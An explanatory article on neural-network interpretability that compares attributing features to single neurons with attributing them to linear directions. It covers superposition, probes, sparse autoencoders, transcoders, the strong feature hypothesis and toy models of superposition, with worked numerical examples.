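# Explaining complex subprocesses in neural networks: single neurons and linear combinations of neurons

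## Neurons, features and the problem of complex subprocesses

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, not a programmer, determines the rules it follows by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The trained network often works very well, but its weights have no comments or variable names, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about how the network arrives at an answer. Interpretability research tries to explain how it does.

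In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 300 works, focusing on research into the internal parts of neural networks. An explanation of these internals has to include a claim that a particular part of the network represents a particular piece of information. Researchers often point to a single neuron, which is one unit of a network layer, but they may instead point to a weighted sum over many neurons. Räuker and colleagues argued that the weighted sum is the more general form. They also worried that a field which mostly displays its best successes could drift towards methods that fail on the more complicated parts of a network.

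### A layer with three neurons

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, predict the next word of a text. Given "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good model continues with "Austin". It might do this in two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Each step would be a subprocess, a part of the network's computation that does an identifiable job. The network would need to represent internally, between the two steps, that the text concerns Texas. A property of the input that a network represents in this way is called a feature.

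Suppose the record is in a layer with only three neurons. For each input, each neuron outputs one number, its activation, and the three activations form a vector. The table gives invented activations for four short texts.

| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 1 + neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A report on Dallas | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| A guide to Houston | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| A rental contract | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
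| A soup recipe | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

No single neuron matches the Texas feature. Neuron 1 outputs 3 for both the Dallas report and the rental contract, so no cut-off on neuron 1 separates the texts about Texas from the rest. The soup recipe causes the same problem for neuron 2, and neuron 3 gives identical outputs for the Dallas report and the contract. However, the sum of neurons 1 and 2 is 5 for both texts about Texas and 3 for the other two.

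That sum is a linear combination of neurons. In general a researcher chooses one weight per neuron, here w = (1, 1, 0), multiplies each activation in the vector h by its weight, and adds up the products:

w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃

Researchers call the list of weights a direction because it is an arrow in the space of possible activation vectors. Single-neuron attribution, the claim that one neuron represents a feature, corresponds to a direction with a single nonzero weight. For example, w = (1, 0, 0) gives a weighted sum that depends only on neuron 1.

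Neuron 1 in the example is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated features, here Texas and contracts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set a stricter test that requires both large activations on the two concepts and evidence that changing the activation changes the model's behaviour in connection with both. The simplest such change is ablation, in which a researcher replaces a unit's activation with zero or its average and observes the effect on the output. Räuker and colleagues point out that a researcher's interpretation of a polysemantic neuron is more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that an attacker can exploit the neuron's unrelated responses to fool the network.

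One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. Three neurons allow only three directions at right angles to one another. If a network with three neurons has to record four features, such as Texas, contracts, recipes and ice hockey, some of the directions must overlap, and a single neuron then contributes to several features. The overlap does limited harm as long as few of the features appear in the same text. Barez and colleagues class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and note that polysemantic neurons can have other causes.

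The word "feature" is harder to define than the Texas example suggests. Olah tries several definitions in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from 2022. Defining a feature as a meaningful property that a person can put into words excludes features that people do not understand. If a feature is any function of the input, a "car and cat detector" counts as much as a car detector, although the combination looks arbitrary. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's representation breaks down, but admits that this is fuzzy. The difficulty matters particularly for directions, because every list of weights defines one and most will be arbitrary mixtures. A researcher therefore needs a reason to treat any one direction as a feature.

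### Neurons and the residual stream in a language model

Nearly all the language models that researchers study are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, and its layers update that vector by addition. This running sum is the residual stream. Each block of the model contains an attention module, which moves information between positions, and an MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write a block in two lines:

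h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The stream at any depth therefore equals the initial encoding of the word plus everything that the earlier modules have added to it.

The MLP layer contains the neurons in the ordinary sense. In its classic form it computes

MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. For each neuron, one row of W₁ gives a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream. The nonlinear function σ turns that sum into the neuron's activation. σ is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then adds one column of W₂, multiplied by its activation, back to the stream. So each neuron has an input direction and an output direction. If a neuron's input direction detected Dallas and its output direction added Texas, the neuron would carry out the first subprocess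 of the example by itself.

Many newer models, including Llama 3, use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two lists of input weights rather than one. The neuron uses them to compute two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and outputs σ(g) × u. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) recovers a single input direction by splitting each neuron according to the sign of its activation. When the activation is large, the neuron is approximately selective for the sum of the two weight lists if u is positive, and for the u list minus the g list if u is negative. The output direction is the same vector in both cases, with the sign reversed. Under this split, one gated neuron is a candidate for two features. In image networks, "neuron" can also mean a whole feature map, which is one pattern detector applied across the image, and Räuker and colleagues follow this common usage.

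The function σ acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neurons a status that other directions lack. If two neurons have weighted sums (1, −1), ReLU turns the pair into (1, 0). But if we rotate the pair by 45 degrees anticlockwise, apply ReLU, and rotate back, we get (1, −1). The layer therefore computes something different when σ is applied along different axes. Researchers call a set of axes singled out in this way a privileged basis.

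The residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the entire stream and adjusting every weight table that reads from it or writes to it would, rescaling steps aside, produce a model with exactly the same outputs. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single entry of the stream to mean anything. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) distinguishes between an MLP layer's activations, taken straight after σ, which have a privileged basis, and the layer's outputs, after W₂ has mixed the activations, which do not. A study that finds single coordinates of the residual stream or of an MLP layer's output unreadable therefore provides little evidence about neurons.

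Olah explains the effect of a privileged basis by comparing it to computer memory. Processors have operations that act on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information together in a byte instead of scattering it across memory. Activation functions similarly encourage features to align with neurons. A network would be much easier to reverse engineer if its features aligned this way, but Olah concedes that many neurons do not fit this pattern.

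### How researchers find a direction

The Texas direction is easy to spot in a table with four rows. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so researchers use a few standard procedures to find directions in it.

The simplest is the difference of means. A researcher collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, records the activation vectors, and subtracts one average from the other:

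w = average of h over texts about Texas − average of h over other texts

In the example, the averages are (2.5, 2.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), and their difference is (1, 1, 0), which is the direction from the table. To score a new text, the researcher computes w · h.

A linear probe starts from the same labelled texts but fits the weights to a prediction task. The probe is a simple classifier that computes

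ŷ = g(w · h + b)

where g converts the score into a probability. A fitting procedure adjusts w and b until the predictions match the labels as well as possible. With w = (1, 1, 0) and b = −4, the Texas texts in the example score +1 and the others −1. A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the activations. Whether the model makes any use of that information is a separate matter, and one way to investigate it is to ablate the direction. The researcher subtracts from h the part that lies along w,

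h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

and then runs the rest of the model on what remains. For the Dallas report this turns (3, 2, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), on which the Texas score is zero. If the model's behaviour then changes, the information mattered. If it stays the same, the model may still hold a second copy somewhere else.

Principal component analysis does without labels. It finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on:

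v₁ = the direction of length 1 for which v₁ · h has the greatest variance across texts

Researchers report the result as variance explained, the share of the variation, from 0 to 1, that a component accounts for. The weakness of the method is that the component with the most variance may not be the most interesting one. For the four texts, the first component is roughly (1, −1, 0.4), with 0.83 of the variance, and it separates the contract from the recipe, with the Texas texts in between. The Texas direction comes second, with 0.15. The components must also be at right angles to each other, so they cannot match features whose directions overlap.

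Sparse autoencoders address the case in which features outnumber neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that a researcher trains on the activations of the first. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and record the activation vectors h at one place in the model.
2. Encode each vector as a much longer list of numbers, z = ReLU(Eh + b), where E is a table of weights.
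3. Rebuild the vector as a sum of directions, ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with one learned direction d for each entry of z.
4. Adjust all these weights to make ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …) as small as possible.

The first term in step 4 rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so that most entries of z are zero for any one text, and the researcher sets its strength with λ. Barez and colleagues explain that the penalty uses the sum of the entries instead of a count of the nonzero ones because the count is flat almost everywhere, which leaves training no slope to follow. They also explain why each direction usually has a fixed length of 1. Without that rule, training could lower the penalty without making the list any sparser, by shrinking every z and lengthening every d to compensate.

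The resulting directions are candidate features, and someone still has to work out what each one means, typically by examining the texts on which it is most active. The list of features is also not the only possible one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, explains that if two features always occur together in the recorded activations, no method that relies on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. For example, if every training text about Texas also mentioned barbecue, a sparse autoencoder could return one feature for both.

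A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one place, and leaves open how the model computed them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) illustrates the gap with a feature for Polish surnames that is active before an MLP layer. On one input, an intervention may show that this feature helps to switch on some other feature after the layer. There could be other inputs on which the surname feature is active and the later feature stays silent, and an analysis of one input will not reveal them. A transcoder is a second network that imitates the MLP layer itself. It takes the layer's input x and predicts the layer's output y:

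z = ReLU(Ex + b), ŷ = Dz + c

Training adjusts the transcoder's weights, but not the language model's, to minimise ‖y − ŷ‖² plus the same kind of penalty on z. It can run over billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 entries in z. The term "learned features" refers to the directions that a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder finds. Because a transcoder's connections from x to z and from z to y are fixed weights, a researcher can read off how one of its learned features tends to affect the output for inputs in general. Researchers often use learned features as building blocks for circuits, small sets of units and connections that are supposed to produce a given behaviour.

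A transcoder and a classic MLP layer both compute a weighted sum, apply a nonlinear function, and then compute another weighted sum. The transcoder is wider, and far fewer of its units are active at once. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* uses this similarity to treat the original MLP layer as a narrow transcoder, keeping only the k largest neuron activations on each input. Neurons and learned features are therefore more alike than the contrast between "one neuron" and "many neurons" implies.

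Differences of means and probes need labelled examples, so they can find only features that a researcher has already thought of. Principal components, sparse autoencoders and transcoders don't need labels and can find features that nobody expected, but they leave the researcher with many directions to interpret.

### The argument of the survey

The first version of *Toward Transparent AI*, from July 2022, made "depth" a requirement for any interpretability method. In the 2023 version, the argument about complex subprocesses appears under a warning that cherry-picking is harmful and pervasive. Räuker and colleagues argue that because networks are hard to analyse, many papers present individual cases in which a method worked very well, often in toy models. This can lead readers to overrate the method and can bias progress towards methods that cannot explain complex subprocesses.

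Their example is the choice between neurons and directions. They write that attributing a feature to a linear combination of neurons is "strictly more general than attributing it to ...". They add that some features or computations are likely to be naturally easier for humans to understand than others. They conclude that methods useful only for simple subprocesses "may be poorly-equipped for studying networks in general", so they ask researchers to test methods on tasks chosen at random or by an adversary.

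The argument is only a few sentences long and includes no evidence for its separate steps. Its claims become less certain, from the mathematical statement "strictly more general", to the claim that some features are "likely" easier to understand, to the harm to the field that "might" happen.

The word "simple" is also ambiguous. A feature can be simple in location, because one neuron represents it, or simple in meaning, because a person understands it immediately. A subprocess can be simple in its computation, because it takes only one step. In the three-neuron example, "this text is about Texas" is simple in meaning, but no single neuron represents it. One neuron could also represent something that no human language has a word for.

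If simplicity of location, meaning and computation always went together, a researcher who collected features located in single neurons would also be selecting simple meanings and short computations, and the bias described in the survey would follow almost automatically. If they don't always go together, moving from neurons to directions does less than the argument implies. It would let a method locate more kinds of features, but researchers could still favor readable examples, since directions are just as easy to cherry-pick as neurons.

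The argument therefore breaks into three claims, which call for different kinds of evidence:

1. A linear combination of neurons is strictly more general than a single neuron as a way to say where a network represents a feature. Mathematics can decide this much, but only measurements on trained networks can show how often the extra generality is needed.
2. Some features are probably easier for people to understand than others. Testing this takes studies of readers, human or automated, and networks whose features a researcher knows in advance.
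3. Methods that handle only simple subprocesses could therefore bias the field. The evidence here has to come from how much of a network the existing explanations cover, and from which methods researchers went on to develop.

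## Why a linear combination of neurons is more general, and where it stops

Räuker and colleagues correctly call linear combinations of neurons "strictly" more general than single neurons. In a layer of n neurons with activations h₁ to hₙ, attributing a feature to neuron i means giving that neuron weight 1 and every other neuron weight 0, so every single-neuron attribution is also a linear combination. The reverse is false when two neurons, say 1 and 2, vary independently, because neither neuron's activation alone determines h₁ + h₂.

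A layer of n neurons has n axes, one for each neuron, but infinitely many directions, so a direction picked at random has probability zero of lying on an axis. A search over all directions includes every neuron, so the best direction fits the data used for the search at least as well as the best neuron does.

If a network gave each feature a neuron of its own, though, the extra directions would add nothing.

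### Four features spread over four neurons

An example at the opposite extreme shows how much a single neuron can miss. Suppose a layer represents four independent features, f₁ to f₄, each with variance 1, and mixes them as follows:

h₁ = ½(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄)

h₂ = ½(f₁ − f₂ + f₃ − f₄)

h₃ = ½(f₁ + f₂ − f₃ − f₄)

h₄ = ½(f₁ − f₂ − f₃ + f₄)

If the features have the values (3, 1, 0, 2), the neurons output (3, 0, 1, 2). The weights (½, ½, ½, ½) recover f₁, since ½(3 + 0 + 1 + 2) = 3, and the weights (½, −½, ½, −½) recover f₂ = 1. This works for any feature values, so the right combination explains all of a feature's variance.

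A single neuron explains much less of a feature's variance. The variance of h₁ is 4 × ¼ = 1, and its covariance with f₁ is ½. The fraction of f₁'s variance that h₁ explains is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, which is ¼. Every other pairing of a neuron with a feature also gives ¼, so no neuron is a better choice than any other.

The same pattern of plus and minus signs extends to 1,024 neurons, with entries of plus or minus 1/32. The best single neuron then explains 1/1,024 of a feature's variance, while the right linear combination still explains all of it. Because the neurons are uncorrelated, the shares they explain add up, so any hundred neurons together explain less than a tenth of the variance. A researcher who inspected this layer one neuron at a time would probably conclude that it didn't represent the feature.

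All the neurons in this example are polysemantic, although the layer has exactly as many neurons as features. Polysemantic neurons can therefore arise without superposition, which agrees with a 2024 result by Lecomte and others that Barez and colleagues cite. Olah gives a similar example with word vectors, which have directions for singular–plural, male–female and large–small. Rotating the vectors could turn those directions into axes.

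### What the next layer can read

Mixing features in this way loses nothing if the next step is a weighted sum. Suppose a neuron in the next layer must compute the sum r · f of the original features but receives only h. Since each feature is a weighted sum of the activations, some list of weights on h produces the same number. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) quotes Elhage and colleagues' explanation of why this matters. A typical layer applies a linear function and then a nonlinearity, so a neuron can pick out a linearly represented feature in one step. Using a feature in another format would take more steps.

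This is a reason to expect networks to favour directions, though it doesn't prove that they do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that the theoretical results on how training promotes linear structure apply only to a model's last layer. But in experiments, the clearest linear structure appears in the middle layers, and nobody has explained the mismatch.

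The same reasoning shows why a rotation of the residual stream leaves a model's outputs unchanged. Replace the stream h by Rh, where R is any rotation, and replace an MLP layer's input weights W₁ by W₁Rᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. Each neuron then receives

(W₁Rᵀ)(Rh) = W₁h

which is the same weighted sum as before, so its activation does not change. Rotating the output weights and constants, to RW₂ and Rb₂, makes the layer write its result in the new coordinates. The other tables that read from the stream or write to it change in the same way. A feature that used to lie along coordinate 512 may now involve every coordinate.

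The nonlinearity inside an MLP layer rules out such rotations, although a researcher can still reorder ReLU neurons, or multiply one by a positive number and compensate elsewhere. In the four-feature example, ReLU distorts the mixed features. Suppose only f₂ is present, with the value 3. The mixed layer's weighted sums are (1.5, −1.5, 1.5, −1.5), and ReLU clips them to (1.5, 0, 1.5, 0). Reading the features back with the old weights gives 1.5 for f₂, which is half its true value, and 1.5 for f₁, which is absent from the input. If each feature had its own neuron, ReLU would leave the values (0, 3, 0, 0) unchanged.

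Adding a large constant to every neuron would prevent the clipping, but ReLU would then have no effect, and the layer could compute only linear functions. So giving a feature its own neuron helps when the layer must apply a threshold to that feature without disturbing the others. Sharing neurons can still be better when there are too few for every feature to have its own.

### How many directions fit

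In an n-dimensional space, at most n directions can all be exactly at right angles to one another. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025) calls two vectors ε-almost orthogonal if the cosine of the angle between them is between −ε and ε. For ε = 0.1, that allows angles from about 84 to 96 degrees. When n is large, far more than n directions can be almost orthogonal to one another.

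Garg and colleagues give the standard argument:

1. Build M vectors by tossing a coin for every entry and writing +1/√n or −1/√n. Each vector has length 1.
2. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of n random terms, each +1/n or −1/n, which mostly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on sums of independent random terms, the chance that the total falls outside the range from −ε to ε is at most 2e^(−nε²/2).
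3. There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair fails is less than M²e^(−nε²/2).
4. If this number is at most 1, some sequence of coin tosses succeeds, so a suitable set exists. That holds for M up to e^(nε²/4).

The number of directions therefore grows exponentially with n. *Approximation with Random Bases* (2015) derives the same rate for random vectors. More vectors fit when they are chosen carefully instead of at random, and *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) reports a result by Kainen and Kůrková that at least e^(nε²/2) fit. The table applies both formulas with ε = 0.1 to the residual streams of three language models, using widths from Luisto.

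| Model | Width n | Random vectors, e^(nε²/4) | Kainen and Kůrková, e^(nε²/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 7 | 47 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 28,000 | 780 million |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10²⁶ |

The formulas give guaranteed minimums, and the true maximum may be much higher. In the first row they are useless, since 768 exactly orthogonal directions fit. Luisto warns that the usual asymptotic results give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. The constants also matter a great deal. A more conservative lemma in *Attention under Bounded Key-Query Similarity* (2026) guarantees only about 460 directions for n = 4,096. A looser tolerance raises the guarantee. With ε = 0.2, Kainen and Kůrková's formula gives 4.7 million directions even for GPT-2 small.

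None of this shows that trained models use the available room. Luisto measured the vectors that models use to encode their vocabulary and found that the average cosine between them was 0.27 in GPT-2 and 0.44 in one version of BERT, an older language model, which is far from orthogonal. But a word presumably combines many features, so word vectors can overlap even if the feature directions don't. Small networks called toy models of superposition do learn to overlap their features.

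Errors from small overlaps also add up. If k features are active at once, each with a strength of at most 1, and each overlaps by up to μ with the direction being read, the reading can be wrong by as much as kμ. Garg and colleagues use this to show that about k² log m neurons are enough to store m features and read any of them with a weighted sum, within a fixed error. They also prove that linear reading cannot use many fewer. Nonlinear decoding needs only about k log(m/k) neurons. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the neurons needed for linear reading but only roughly doubles them for nonlinear decoding.

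The same work separates two meanings of "the direction of a feature": the vector the feature adds to the activations, and the vector used to read the feature back. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to two neurons for each unit of strength, and "happy" adds (1, 1). A text with cat = 2 and happy = 3 produces (5, 3). Reading "cat" with the vector it adds, (1, 0), gives 5, because this also counts the 3 from "happy". The weights (1, −1) give the correct answer, 2. With many texts in which the two features vary independently, a difference of means would find (1, 0), while a well-fitted linear probe would find (1, −1). Garg and colleagues show that in principle the two vectors can be almost at right angles, although they point in nearly the same direction if both have a length close to 1. Researchers who disagree about a feature's direction may therefore have measured different vectors.

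### What a good fit is worth

A method that can choose among so many directions can also fit patterns that mean nothing. Thomas Cover's function-counting theorem, from 1965, says how many. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line. Give each point a yes or no label. A linear probe separates the labels if some hyperplane, the set of points where w · h + b = 0, has all the yes points on one side and all the no points on the other. The number of labellings for which this is possible is

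C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d)]

When N is at most d + 1, the bracket includes every way of choosing from N − 1 objects, so it equals 2^(N−1). The formula then gives 2^N, the number of possible labellings.

So if a researcher labels 1,000 texts by tossing a coin and records a layer of 1,024 neurons, some direction will separate the heads from the tails perfectly. Even with 2,050 texts, some hyperplane will separate the two classes for half of all possible labellings. If the activations vary in only a few hundred dimensions, d is that smaller number, and the risk of fitting random labels is lower.

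Single neurons are much less likely than directions to match a set of labels by chance. A cut-off on one neuron can split N texts in at most 2N ways, counting both choices of which side means yes. With 1,024 neurons, this gives at most 204,800 of the roughly 10³⁰ possible labellings of 100 texts. A single neuron that perfectly matched the labels of those texts would therefore be very hard to explain as an accident, although a direction that matched them would be no evidence of anything.

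The usual remedy is to test the direction on texts that weren't used to choose it, where a probe fitted to labels assigned by coin toss should score about 50%. This guards against chance fits, but the label may still correlate with an irrelevant property of the texts, such as their length. Researchers have documented several kinds of false findings that arise from the freedom to choose a direction.

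### Features that no single direction captures

According to Cover's formula, a straight line can separate the two labels in 14 of the 16 possible labellings of four points in a plane. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings are those in which opposite corners match and adjacent corners differ. These correspond to exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two statements is true, and to its opposite. An example of exclusive-or is "this text is about Texas or about contracts, but not both".

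Let x and y be 1 or 0 depending on whether each statement is true, and take any weighted sum g(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y + b. Then

g(0, 0) + g(1, 1) = w₁ + w₂ + 2b = g(1, 0) + g(0, 1)

A weighted sum of two binary features x and y cannot compute their exclusive-or. For any weights, the sum's values at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to the same total as its values at (0,1) and (1,0), but exclusive-or would need totals of 0 and 2. Applying a cut-off to the weighted sum doesn't help, because both values in the first pair would have to fall below it and both in the second pair above it, which would make the totals unequal. If all four cases are equally common, the best weighted sum explains none of the variance in the exclusive-or.

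Linear probes seem to have missed information in a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues describe how Nanda and colleagues used such probes in 2023 to try to read the board from the model's activations. Probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. Whether a stone is black is the exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the player about to move and whether that player is white. If a model represents those two facts as separate directions, a linear probe for colour will therefore do poorly, even though the model has all the information needed to work out the colour. The researchers had to guess the right feature before the linear method worked.

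The next layer can turn an exclusive-or into a direction. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

a = ReLU(x + y), b = ReLU(x + y − 1)

The combination a − 2b is 0 when neither statement is true, 1 when exactly one is, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are. If all four cases are equally common, neuron a alone explains none of the variance in exclusive-or, neuron b alone explains a third, and the direction (1, −2) explains all of it. So whether a feature has a direction depends on the layer.

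Other features need more than one dimension. The best-known example is the days of the week, which Engels and colleagues found arranged in a circle in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In an idealised version, the seven days are equally spaced around a circle, starting with Monday at (1, 0). The first coordinate is 1.00 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. The second coordinate distinguishes the days in each pair. Moving forward two days means rotating two sevenths of the way around the circle, which requires both coordinates.

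How much this limits directions depends on which feature the researcher is looking for. A direction that points at Tuesday gives 1.00 for Tuesday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so it is still easy to detect Tuesday linearly. But no single direction gives the position in the week. A researcher who found seven separate day directions would have accurate detectors but could easily miss the circle that makes counting forward possible.

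Lee and colleagues list further shapes, including spirals for numbers in some language models that add two-digit numbers. They also describe a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sequence step by step, in which the position of a word lies on concentric shells, so the length of the activation vector carries information as well as its angle. Räuker and colleagues had already noted in 2022 that one direction can correspond to unrelated concepts depending on the magnitude of the vector. Sometimes researchers found no linear form. In two language models, the relation between countries and capitals was linear, but the relation between companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often in the training text, was not.

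A feature may also extend beyond the layer under study. Barez and colleagues use refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but finding one direction that works does not rule out others, and the model may encode refusal across several layers and components. Researchers can extend the list of weights to cover several layers at once, which restores some generality but makes accidental fits more likely.

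### Locating a feature and explaining how the network computes it

In the exclusive-or network, the direction (1, −2) gives the location of the answer, but explaining how the network computes it also requires the input weights of the two neurons, their different thresholds, and the fact that the second neuron is active only when both statements are true.

Lee and colleagues think researchers also confuse whether a model forms a representation, which a probe can show, with whether later computation uses it, which takes an intervention to show. They propose that anyone who claims a representation is linear should name the model, the place in it, the feature, the set of texts and an acceptable error, and say whether the claim concerns formation or use. A claim as specific as "Layer 12 of this model represents Texas linearly in news articles" can be tested and found false. It is practically impossible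 to disprove "Models represent some features linearly", because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant.

### The strong feature hypothesis

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a 2024 essay by Lewis Smith, argues against the hope of explaining an entire network by listing its directions, even if directions work for many features. Smith worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong one, that they represent all features that way. To conclude that a long enough catalogue of directions would completely describe a network, one needs both the strong hypothesis and a separate assumption, that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. Some researchers had hoped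 to make models safe by compiling such a catalogue and checking every entry.

Smith accepts the weak hypothesis and doubts the rest. It isn't obvious which concepts should have their own directions. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem like simple concepts, and it's unclear whether a network should have a direction for one, the other or both. A longer list of directions can also be a worse description of the network. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six directions are enough. A sparse autoencoder with spare capacity may instead learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, which hides the fact that colour and shape are independent.

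Some directions may have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, for example, and a network could store one as a direction. A researcher would struggle to understand it from the texts that activate it, because the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or the output. In the survey's terms, such a feature would have a simple location but a meaning that is hard to work out.

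Smith's most radical objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can have knowledge without storing it explicitly anywhere. The chess program AlphaZero may prefer one move to another because a long search through possible continuations favoured it. The reason for that preference is spread over the whole search rather than held in any one component. An AI system might likewise pursue a goal without a direction that represents it. The example has a weakness, since AlphaZero's search is ordinary program code wrapped around a neural network, and Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The example shows that explicit features are not strictly necessary, but it doesn't show how much language models do without them.

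Even if a researcher is right that a network recognises Arabic "with an Arabic feature", they still have to explain how the network computes that feature. The network might only check for letters of the Arabic alphabet, or it might be sensitive to grammar.

One reader of the essay objected that researchers could not use existing techniques to tell whether the strong hypothesis was false, or true with directions that people fail to understand. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that did not fit the model of one-dimensional features would be evidence against the hypothesis, and gave the circle of days as an example. Another reader defended directions by arguing that a network needs a boundary to make a decision, and that a boundary has a direction perpendicular to it. Smith considered this an empirical question and thought the many robust examples were a better argument than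 the theory.

Many researchers now agree that the strong hypothesis goes too far. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes it as almost certainly false for transformers, but says that directions approximate some understandable features well. Barez and colleagues call the linear hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings. In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that its title had been too cautious, but considered a version of the hypothesis that makes no claim about human understanding more defensible.

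Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) have since defended that version more rigorously in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Smith had complained that if a network really had a fixed set of basic directions, a large enough sparse autoencoder should converge on them, and that nobody had seen this even in toy models. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg assume that activations are sums of a few directions from a large fixed set. They prove that, if the inputs contain a rich enough variety of combinations, any smaller set that describes all the activations exactly must use at least twice as many directions for some input.

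They illustrate the pressure towards basic units with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. The word saves space until a tree appears alone. Describing that tree takes the invented word plus a second one meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would have been better.

Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that sparse autoencoders of increasing size should keep the most common features and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which convert a text into a single vector, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features. In autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had a match in every larger size they tried. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their features. For principal components, the overlap was mostly 0% and never more than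 15%. Some broad features disappeared in medium-sized autoencoders, where narrower ones replaced them, but came back in the largest.

These results answer part of Smith's complaint by making it harder to dismiss learned directions as accidents of an autoencoder's size, although about 30% of the features in the smaller autoencoders failed the persistence test. But a direction can be stable without a person understanding it or the model using it. The uniqueness theorem also assumes that activations are sums of directions, so it can't rule out other kinds of representation in a network.

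## Small networks built so that the right answer is known

Nobody knows the full set of true features in an ordinary language model, so researchers can't check a claim that a neuron or direction represents a particular feature against a known answer. They can instead choose the features themselves and train a small network to store them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used such networks to show that superposition can occur and to work out when a feature has a dedicated neuron.

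### Five features in two dimensions

Each input to the toy model is a list x of n invented features. A feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a vector h with only m entries and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that feature i adds to h, and the network reads the feature back with the same direction. Training adjusts W and b to reduce

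L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

summed over features and inputs. The importance Iᵢ sets the cost of an error on feature i. It need have no connection with how easily a person would understand the feature.

The trade-off is easiest to see with two features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and drop the other, or it can store both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). Storing both causes errors only when both features are present at once. The input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and readings of 0.8 and −0.8, and ReLU turns the negative reading into 0, so the output is correct. The input (0.8, 0.6) gives h = 0.2 and an output of (0.2, 0), which is wrong for both features.

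Suppose feature 1 has importance 1, feature 2 has importance I, and each is present with probability p = 1 − S. If the network outputs the average value of any feature it drops, the expected losses are:

| Choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Keep feature 1, drop feature 2 | I(p/3 − p²/4) |
| Keep feature 2, drop feature 1 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Store both in opposite directions | (1 + I)p²/6 |

When p is small, p² is far smaller than p, so sharing is the best choice over a wide range of I. With p = 0.1, that range is about 0.06 to 17.5. With p = 0.5, it is only 0.67 to 1.5, and above p = 4/7 sharing is never best. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many settings and found the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them. Sharing helps only because ReLU cuts off the negative readings. A network without ReLU does no better by storing more features than it has dimensions,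 so it keeps only the most important ones.

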